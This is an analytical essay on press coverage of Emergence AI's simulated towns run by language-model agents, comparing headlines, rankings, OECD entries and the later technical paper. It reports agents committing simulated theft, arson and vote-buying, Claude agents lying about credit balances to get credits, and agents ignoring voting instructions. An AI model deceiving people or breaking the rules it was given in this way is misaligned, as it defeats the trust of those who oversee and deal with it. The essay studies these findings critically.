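Kotaku, a video game site that cited Fortune, misunderstood the experiment as a test of Grok's ability to look after "a population's wellbeing" and listed murder among the results. The town had no tool for killing, although a theft or a fire could leave an agent unable to recharge.

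An accurate phrase would have fitted into a headline as easily as the shorthand "run by Grok". The Spanish newspaper La Razón described a society "habitada por IAs" (inhabited by AIs), and the Turkish news agency Anadolu used "Grok-powered AI society".

### Who ranked the models first

The ranking predates Fortune's article. Emergence AI's post of 14 May describes Claude as having "the strongest social stability" and Gemini as having the highest levels of disorder. Unilad Tech reported the worlds' scores a day later, and on 21 May Malwarebytes placed Gemini "somewhere in the middle", which implies an order. Fortune moved the comparison from the body of the story into the headline.

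Gizmodo may have done so at about the same time. Its article, headlined "Grok Oversaw a Crime Spree", goes through the models from "the good" to "the ugly". The page has no date, so it isn't clear whether Gizmodo or Fortune published first.

Fortune's version was influential. Kotaku and IBTimes UK both cited it. In *Different AI Models Ran Simulated Societies* (2026), Ground News, a site that groups coverage of the same event, credits Fortune with breaking the news on 28 May, although the Guardian and Channel 4 had covered the experiment two weeks earlier. The ranking was in a sense a separate story, and the site's software may have treated it as one.

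Other outlets reused Fortune's material without crediting it. For example, Barrientos, in *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society*, an article on the consumer technology site Gadget Review, used the same ServiceNow example and Deloitte figure. Barrientos also wrote that five models had been in charge, when there were four models and a mixture. Barrientos ends by turning the experiment into buying advice, telling readers that once an AI assistant runs whole departments, "model choice suddenly matters more than processing speed".

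Riethmüller's article for heise shows similar signs of drawing on Gizmodo's. Both compare the project to SimCity, and both joke that Gemini's agents at least agreed on their false version of reality. Both writers also mistakenly report that the agents could build libraries, town halls and police stations, which the towns already had. This shared mistake is less likely to be a coincidence than the SimCity comparison.

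### What the rankings left out

The outlets that compared the models differed considerably in how much they told readers. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, published by Euronews on 29 May, described each model's outcomes but named no winner in the headline. Desmarais explained normative drift and reported that Claude's agents contributed to crime in the mixed world. However, the article says this world combined "all three models", after a list that omits Claude.

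Felton's *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World*, on the popular science site IFLScience, had one of the most lurid headlines but was one of the fuller reports. It included both the rubber-stamp criticism and the Claude agents' crimes, and reminded readers that language models "are not thinking". In a satirical article for heise, Riethmüller called Gemini's town a mix of "hippie land and robber's den" and wondered whether Claude's near-unanimous votes made its town a perfect world or another East Germany.

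| Article | Claude's rubber-stamp voting | Claude agents' crimes in the mixed world | The company sells the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelo, Fortune | Only that dissent was rare | No | No |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Desmarais, Euronews | No | Yes | No |
| Riethmüller, heise | As a joke | No | No |
| Felton, IFLScience | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barrientos, Gadget Review | Only that votes were nearly unanimous | No | No |
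| ThePrint | No | Yes | No |

None of the seven articles mentions that each world's figures came from a single run, or that the company declined to make causal claims about the models. Most of the writers had seen at least part of the company's post, since five of the articles quote the same sentence from its conclusion, about agents that "do not simply follow static rules mechanically". The disclaimer about causal claims comes only a few paragraphs before that sentence.

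ThePrint's feature combines the romance, the ranking and the battlefield, and gives Grok 204 crimes instead of 183 without explaining the number. It also calls Claude's world a "15-article deliberative democracy", although Akkil and colleagues count 32 new articles there. These two differences from the published run suggest that ThePrint used another source, possibly the company's video about the experiment, which it mentions. The figures could also come from another run or an earlier stage of the count, or ThePrint could have made a mistake. If the 204 comes from another run, it is rare evidence of how much the totals varied between runs.

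### Counting the headlines

The online list of press cuttings gives a rough idea of how common the ranking was. It contains 43 separate links, or 47 if you include four previews that only describe an outlet. The table puts each headline in one group by its main emphasis.

| Main stress of the headline | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, arson or other crime | 10 | ThePrint: "They fall in love, kill themselves, commit arson" |
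| Collapse or death | 10 | The Neuron: "Grok killed a whole town in 4 days" |
| Comparison of models or worlds | 9 | Yellow.com: "Grok Collapsed In 4 Days, Claude Built Order" |
| Policy or safeguards | 2 | Verdict: "Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails" |
| Other | 12 | BBC World Service: "What do AI agents do when humans aren't watching?" |

Several headlines fit more than one group. Gizmodo's, for example, is grouped under crime here but also implies a ranking. Both policy headlines belong to the same Verdict article, which MSN republished, so only one newsroom on the list led with the remedy the company was promoting.

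Fifteen headlines name at least one of the four models, and all fifteen name Grok. Seven name Claude. Only four name Gemini, always alongside the other three models, although its agents committed the most crimes. No headline singles out GPT-5-mini, whose ten agents also all died. VICE wrote only that "This One Destroyed Everything in Just 4 Days", so readers had to click to find out which model it meant.

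The list is one compiler's collection, not a fair sample of the coverage, so its counts can't show what most readers saw. The page doesn't name the compiler, but it is on CoverageBook, a service that public relations teams use to show clients their press coverage, so Emergence AI or an agency working for it most likely put the list together. The list omits Modernity, ZeroHedge, all Russian outlets and even the Guardian. It also includes items with little apparent connection to the town, such as a general guide to AI agents whose web address is dated 25 March, seven weeks before the company published its results.

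### Elon Musk's Grok

Several headlines name Grok's owner, Elon Musk. According to *Claude Achieves Full Survival and Zero Crime*, in the South Korean paper The Asia Business Daily, the British news site the Independent reported the experiment on 1 June under the headline "Elon Musk's Grok destroyed the world after just four days in an AI simulation". The Business Standard's *AI experiment puts Musk's Grok in charge* also relayed the story. *What Happens When AI Runs Society?*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, also names Musk, and its summary mentions Claude without naming an owner.

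Journalists have an ordinary reason to mention Musk, because many readers know him better than they know Grok and journalists often identify a product by its famous owner. But naming him also gives readers someone to blame. Musk had no role in the experiment, and Emergence AI chose the model version, wrote the prompts and supplied the arson tool. Yet Gizmodo used its subheading to speculate about what would happen if "Elon Musk's bot ruled the world", and Riethmüller concluded that Grok's town would please its "founding father".

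Kotaku's writer, who watched parts of the Grok run, went furthest, suggesting that Grok "might be a genuine psychopath" and asking what Musk was feeding it. As evidence, the article cited Grok's opening move, to "manufacture public conflict". But that was the conflict mediator's job in every world, so it probably reflects a role description more than Grok's character. Kotaku also laughed at "Grok's headlines", such as one about a theft epidemic, though the agents didn't write the towns' newspapers. It did point out that Gemini had committed more crimes.

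Grok's reputation made the violence in its town easy to believe. Gizmodo described the model as "known for lacking guardrails". But the prompt told the agents that they ran on Grok, and they may have acted to match its reputation, so the violence is weaker evidence for that reputation than it seems. Emergence AI could have tested this by removing the name or replacing it with another model's.

Naming Musk in the headline also obscures how close Grok and Gemini were in crimes per day. None of the outlets discussed here mentioned the head of Google in its headline.

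### Two entries in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's incident monitor now has two entries for one experiment because the story changed. The first, from 14 May, describes agents that committed arson and deleted themselves. The second, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, dated 1 June, describes leading models "tasked with governing virtual societies". Software generated both summaries, and each follows the version of the story that was circulating at the time.

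According to the second summary, Claude and Gemini "maintained order" while "Elon Musk's Grok AI" caused complete collapse. But the Gemini world had 683 crimes. The error may come from the survival figures, because all ten Gemini agents lived to the end. The first OECD entry named Gemini as one of the models behind the arson and theft, so the two entries contradict each other about the same 15 days.

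The second entry lists the industry as "Real estate" and the type of harm as "Physical (death)", although nobody died and the town existed only in software. The first entry lists the harm as "Other", but its explanation says that the simulated fires and thefts demonstrate "real realized harm".

The second entry also cites Grok's earlier involvement in hate speech and non-consensual images to justify calling the collapse an incident. Those harms affected real people, but they have nothing to do with the town. In effect, the monitor based its classification of a simulation partly on Grok's record elsewhere, and it didn't mention the other three models' records.

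A researcher who downloads the data and counts entries by type of harm would include Emergence World twice, once as a physical death.

### What one run can rank

The ranking corrected the biggest error in the first retellings, because a writer who compares models has to explain that there was more than one town.

Part of the ranking also seems fairly reliable. If the general character of each world stayed the same across runs, as the company wrote, Fortune's headline reasonably describes the single-model worlds, as long as "safest" means few crimes and no deaths.

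The ranking below Claude depends on the measure. By total crimes, GPT-5-mini comes second and Gemini last. By survival, Gemini ties with Claude for first place, and GPT-5-mini and Grok are at the bottom. The company considers debate healthy when 55% to 85% of votes are in favour, and by that standard Grok's short-lived town did better than Claude's. The data do not establish whether a town that fights for 15 days is worse than one that dies out in seven days with little crime.

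Even the crime totals were hard to interpret in May. Gizmodo noticed that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime, and the company's post gives no definition. Readers also couldn't tell whether a repeat would show a similar gap between Grok's 183 crimes and the mixed world's 352. The June paper weakened the ranking further by reporting that agents in the Claude world had lied and noting that the vendors' flagship models might behave differently from the cheaper versions tested.

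Journalists who treated the experiment as a competition were partly following Emergence AI's lead. The company refused to make causal claims about the models, but it published a scoreboard with superlatives. According to ThePrint, its website was already teasing a "second season" with the next generation of models, as a television contest would.

For a business choosing software, the most practical question is how a model behaves alongside other models, which the ranking doesn't cover. A company that took Gadget Review's advice and picked the winner would probably still have to deal with customers' and suppliers' agents running on different models. The mixed world was the closest thing to that situation in the experiment, and it was the only world whose crimes Fortune did not report.

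## The June paper and the coverage since

Emergence AI published its technical paper on 6 June, nine days after Fortune called Claude the safest model in a headline. The paper includes much of what the May post left out, including the agents' instructions, a definition of a crime and a section on the study's limits. It also reports that although the Claude town had no crimes, it had more confirmed lies than any other town, a result that fits poorly with Fortune's headline.

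### Lies in the town without crime

The crime count doesn't include lies, because agents lie using the same messaging tool they use to say hello. For the paper, the researchers added a measure of "soft violations", which are wrongs done through ordinary speech, such as deception, vote-buying, blackmail and bribery. They seem to have added it late, since Emergence AI's GitHub page still listed nine indicators in mid-June, none of them covering lying, and the paper has eleven.

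The typical lie was about money. An agent that still had credits would tell one neighbour after another that it had none and was about to shut down, and ask each for one credit. The researchers confirmed 18 such claims in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed one, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's. The prompt showed each agent its own balance at every turn, so an agent that claimed to have nothing could normally see its true balance. Each prompt also grouped the other residents by how many credits they had, so some neighbours may have been able to tell that the claim was false.

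It isn't clear whether these lies broke the town's rules. The company's list of prohibitions includes deception, but the researchers define soft violations as acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule", and the instructions they reproduce contain no ban on lying. If the company's list is right, Claude's agents broke the rules at least 18 times. But nobody told the agents not to lie if the reproduced instructions are complete, in which case the many outlets that copied the company's list described the rules as stricter than they were.

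### Checking the lies against the ledger

To find the lies, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag possible violations. They then compared each deception flag with the town's records, mainly a ledger with the time of every credit transfer, theft and reward. The software had also recorded an agent's balance whenever the agent recharged or stole, and the researchers could check claims about laws against the proposals and votes.

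| World | Flags for deception | Confirmed lies about credits | Other confirmed deception | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check showed that the classifier had flagged a true complaint as a fabrication, after one Gemini agent said a neighbour had stolen five credits and committed arson. The researchers left open whether the 11 declared experiments count as wrongdoing. The Claude town had passed laws on testing claims, and some of its agents agreed to spread a false statement in public to see how the others would react.

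Some of the confirmed cases outside the Claude town may be mistakes. Genome, a Grok agent in the mixed world, announced "1 CC sent" two seconds after the transfer had failed, and may not have registered the failure. The researchers separately list an agent's talk of a nonexistent resident called Lux as verified misinformation. But the mixed town had voted to create Lux, and the official record marked the proposal as implemented even though Lux never appeared, so an agent that trusted the record would have said the same thing.

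Claude's first place is not very secure either. The mixed world would have 21 lies if all nine of its uncheckable claims were lies. The Grok town produced four confirmed lies in about four days, close to the Claude town's daily rate. One claim sent to five neighbours counts as five, and the researchers trace Claude's 29 flags to roughly six episodes. The classifier probably missed lies everywhere, and it may have missed more in the Gemini town because it is also a Gemini model.

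The timing of the flagged actions is more interesting than the ranking. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until 7 April, the tenth date in the log, and then flagged 29 actions in eight days. A two-day simulation like Smallville would have missed them all. This supports the company's argument for long tests better than the example it used in May, the conduct of Claude's agents in the mixed world.

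Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns the researchers could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes. In one of those two purchases, the seller returned the credits and declared that "the Signal is not for sale".

### What changed when the models mixed

The paper gives the rates behind Emergence AI's May claim that Claude's agents had drifted towards crime in the mixed world. Each rate is a share of all the actions that a model's agents took.

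| Model | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Claude's 0.04% is three acts out of 8,168: one threat and two thefts, all by Kade against Flora. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. "Claude learned crime" is a great exaggeration of one agent's retaliation against one arsonist. The agents' roles may have contributed to the difference between them. Kade was the town's "risk researcher", told to take risks that others avoid, and Lovely was told to be the city's "memory and conscience". Kade had the same role in the all-Claude town and broke no rules there, so the role can't be the whole explanation.

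The evidence on honesty even points the other way. The researchers confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents in the mixed world. The classifier flagged four of their statements, but all four were true offers of credits for votes, which is shady but not deceptive. Claude's agents lied in the all-Claude world but, as far as the audit shows, not in the mixed one, though with only two agents there the difference could be luck.

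Grok's change is much larger. In the mixed world, its agents committed 10 of the 237 listed violations, while Gemini's agents committed 219. The company presented normative drift mainly as a danger, but here a model with a terrible record behaved fairly well alongside other models. A buyer who had read only the headlines would have expected Grok's agents to do serious damage in any town they joined.

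The researchers credit "normative suppression" by a peaceful majority. A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents had different jobs. Anchor and Flora joined the fighting in the all-Grok town from the first day, but both ran on Gemini in the mixed town. One of the three Grok agents there was Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, who had thrown the first punch in the all-Grok town and committed nine of the ten violations in the mixed one. The researchers write that rates follow the model and not the role, but Blackbox's share suggests that the role matters too. Rerunning the mixed town with the roles swapped between models would help separate the two effects.

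The two columns may also measure different things. In the mixed world, the researchers counted actual uses of the violent and criminal tools. They don't state what they counted in the other worlds, but the arithmetic suggests they used the classifier's larger totals, which include failed attempts and mere mentions of a crime. If the 0.4% rate for the GPT-5-mini town were based on its two crimes, the ten agents would have taken only about 500 actions in a week, although a single GPT-5-mini agent in the mixed world took roughly 1,000. If it were based on the classifier's 23 flags, they would have taken about 5,800, which is more believable.

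If that is what happened, Grok's true rate in its own town was about 2%, and it fell roughly fivefold in the mixed world, not tenfold. Gemini's rate in its own town would be about 3.6%, so it would have risen slightly in the mixed world instead of falling slightly.

### 352 crimes or 237

The May post lists 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The researchers don't explain the difference of 115, which could have at least three causes.

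The company may have changed its definition of crime. Its GitHub page lists intimidation under the crime indicator, while the paper counts only punches, thefts and arsons. Dropping threats would lower the total, but the breakdown still seems to include them, because Kade's one entry under violence was a threat. A changed definition therefore doesn't explain much.

Another possible explanation is that the May count included failed attempts, which the paper excludes. That would also fit the paper's two figures for Flora's arsons, 28 in the breakdown and 56 elsewhere. If the May count did include failed attempts, the well-known figures of 683 and 183 probably did too.

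The best explanation may be that the breakdown stops too early, around the end of 7 April. On the tenth day, which was 7 April if the log's first date was day one, Kade accused Flora of burning 27 buildings, and the breakdown lists 28 arsons by Flora. By the end of 7 April the classifier had flagged 248 actions in the mixed world, just above the breakdown's total of 237. It flagged another 162 on 8 April, more than enough to account for the missing 115. According to the May post, the crime count climbed until that day and then levelled off at 352.

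Two details do not fit this explanation. The paper reports that Flora burned 12 buildings on the twelfth day, when the May curve should already have been flat, and the researchers describe the breakdown as covering the mixed world without mentioning a cut-off. The full record of tool calls would quickly settle the question, but it was still unreleased in mid-June.

### What the researchers didn't claim

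The researchers "make no statistical claims about model rankings", because they report only one run of each world. Besides the caveat about cheaper models, they note that every town had the same ten characters for the same 15 days. These limits rule out most of what the press had concluded from the results by then. The researchers also overstep them when they define the crime count, writing that a high number shows a tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", a kind of causal claim they later disown.

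Many headlines used the label "collapse" for Grok's town, and that label came from the researchers' own judgement. They define collapse as the loss of more than half the agents before the simulation ends. By that definition, the GPT-5-mini and mixed towns also collapsed. But the researchers labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", even though their description of that category begins with an intact population and all ten agents there had died. An outlet that relied on the company's labels would naturally have treated Grok's town as the only collapse.

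The crime count also leaves out a good deal of disobedience. The two towns with the fewest recorded crimes, Claude's and GPT-5-mini's, were the ones that most clearly ignored their instructions about voting. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to weigh proposals critically and "not simply vote 'for' everything", but Claude's agents cast 98% of their votes in favour. Under the constitution, non-participation was a violation of civic duty, and GPT-5-mini's agents never voted.

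The researchers changed some of the May conclusions in the paper. Instead of repeating the warning about sudden tipping points, they wrote that the towns had diverged visibly within the first week and that early warning looked achievable. This finding is more hopeful, but the lies in the Claude town started late, which shows that a calm first week can be misleading.

The paper's main observations don't include Mira's vote for its own deletion, which was called a "milestone" in May. Nitta had already told Mishra that the most important lesson was "not any single dramatic event", but the way small differences grew over time. Instead of the doomed romance, the researchers describe Lovely, who published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions on the twelfth day, registered four predictions in advance and laid bricks for a monument to dead neighbours. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history,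 so the monument was less spontaneous than it sounds.

### The May story goes on

The paper made little difference to the coverage. On 11 June the entertainment site Pajiba described the experiment, using the May post's title for it, and warned that the lack of peer review "could technically invalidate the results". A lack of peer review can leave errors undetected but doesn't make results wrong, and the limits listed in the paper were better reasons for caution. ZeroHedge covered the subject again that month by reposting an opinion piece from The Epoch Times.

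Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian university IIT Madras, did more reporting than most. It interviewed three members of the Emergence team for its June issue and presented the experiment as a story about peer pressure. Deepak Akkil, the paper's first author, told the magazine that an agent who is hugged tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. Shaastra printed no figures for this claim, but if true, it would be much stronger evidence for normative drift than Kade's three acts, because hugs are common enough to tally.

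Shaastra then wrote that this explains why Claude's agents "stayed honest in an isolated world", but the ledger shows the opposite. Crime and dishonesty are easy to confuse, and the writer may have finished the article before the paper came out, but the article would mislead readers about the one thing the paper newly measured. Shaastra also reported that society broke down in every world but one, but all ten Gemini agents were still alive and voting at the end.

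Its most useful addition was a comparison with AI Village, a project of the British non-profit AI Digest in which 15 agents had been working together for 435 days. AI Digest co-founder Adam Binksmith called the village an ecosystem to observe, not a controlled experiment. The agents mostly cooperated, but observers also saw frustration and deception. AI Village agents work on real tasks with real computers and have no arson tool, so a business may learn more about its own agents from them than from Emergence World.

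Live Science covered the experiment on 18 September. It called the experiment a recent study and quoted the comparison between ordinary AI tests and exams from the company's blog post. It also described the town's 40 or so locations as "over 40 distinct virtual environments", which makes the experiment sound far larger than five copies of one small town. It did ask in its headline whether agents would behave the same way in the real world. Judging by Satarov's summary, the experts Live Science consulted would not treat the results as a forecast.

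Two months later, *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), an article on the popular science site Sciencing, linked to the paper itself. Yetman also seems to have used the paper, since the article describes the mixed world's government as fragile and its violence as medium, the labels in the paper's summary of results. But the article gives the same crime figures as the May post and omits the lies in the Claude town, which is strange for an article that opens by saying AI agents "lie, cheat, and break rules". It describes Claude's town only as the most stable society, with a strong government and no recorded violence.

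Yetman then suggested that if most of the models committed violence after being told not to, commercial models might also ignore limits on pornography or on helping users break the law. Those limits come largely from training, and vendors test them separately, so a model's response to the town's prompt is weak evidence of whether it would ignore them.

### Critics and repeats

The sharpest early criticism came from bloggers and newsletters. Within days of the May post, AI Governance Lead noted that the town's environment and incentives were designed, that ten agents were a small sample and that no outsider had audited the results. The essayist reamby argued that the simulation itself shapes what agents do, and asked what kind of world they had started in. The appendices later supported reamby's argument. In the town's constitution, stagnation was a breach of the social contract, and the prompts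 included a warning that agents would lose energy and influence if they only observed.

Clay Tech's *I Was Skeptical of the Headline That Only Claude Hit Zero Crime* (2026) appeared on 5 June, the day before the paper. Its author uses Claude daily and distrusted the news because it was so convenient. The post separates three things that the headline merged: committing few crimes, staying alive and being competent. Claude's agents happened to do well on all three, but not on a fourth measure, honesty, because they lied.

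Clay Tech also makes errors. It says the town had a single shared rule, against theft, murder and intimidation, and it attributes 204 crimes to Grok, the same figure ThePrint gives. Because both outlets give the same unexplained number, it is less likely to be one writer's mistake.

Repeating the experiment would properly answer the critics, but no outside group appears to have published a repeat as of early December. It would be difficult because it requires the same model versions, and the Gemini version tested was a preview that may be withdrawn. Emergence AI's licence allows non-commercial research but forbids using its material to evaluate models for commercial purposes, so the model vendors might need permission to check their own products' results. Emergence AI has the other runs of each world and could publish their totals at any time.

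Emergence AI has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning, GPT 5.4 and another mixed town. No results seem to be out yet. The new season would test whether more capable models behave better, and whether reasoning before acting makes a difference for Grok. But if the company changes every model at once and again reports one run of each, readers still won't be able to tell how much of the first season's gap between 0 and 683 crimes was due to chance. Running the old Claude and Grok towns ten more times would be more informative, though less interesting.
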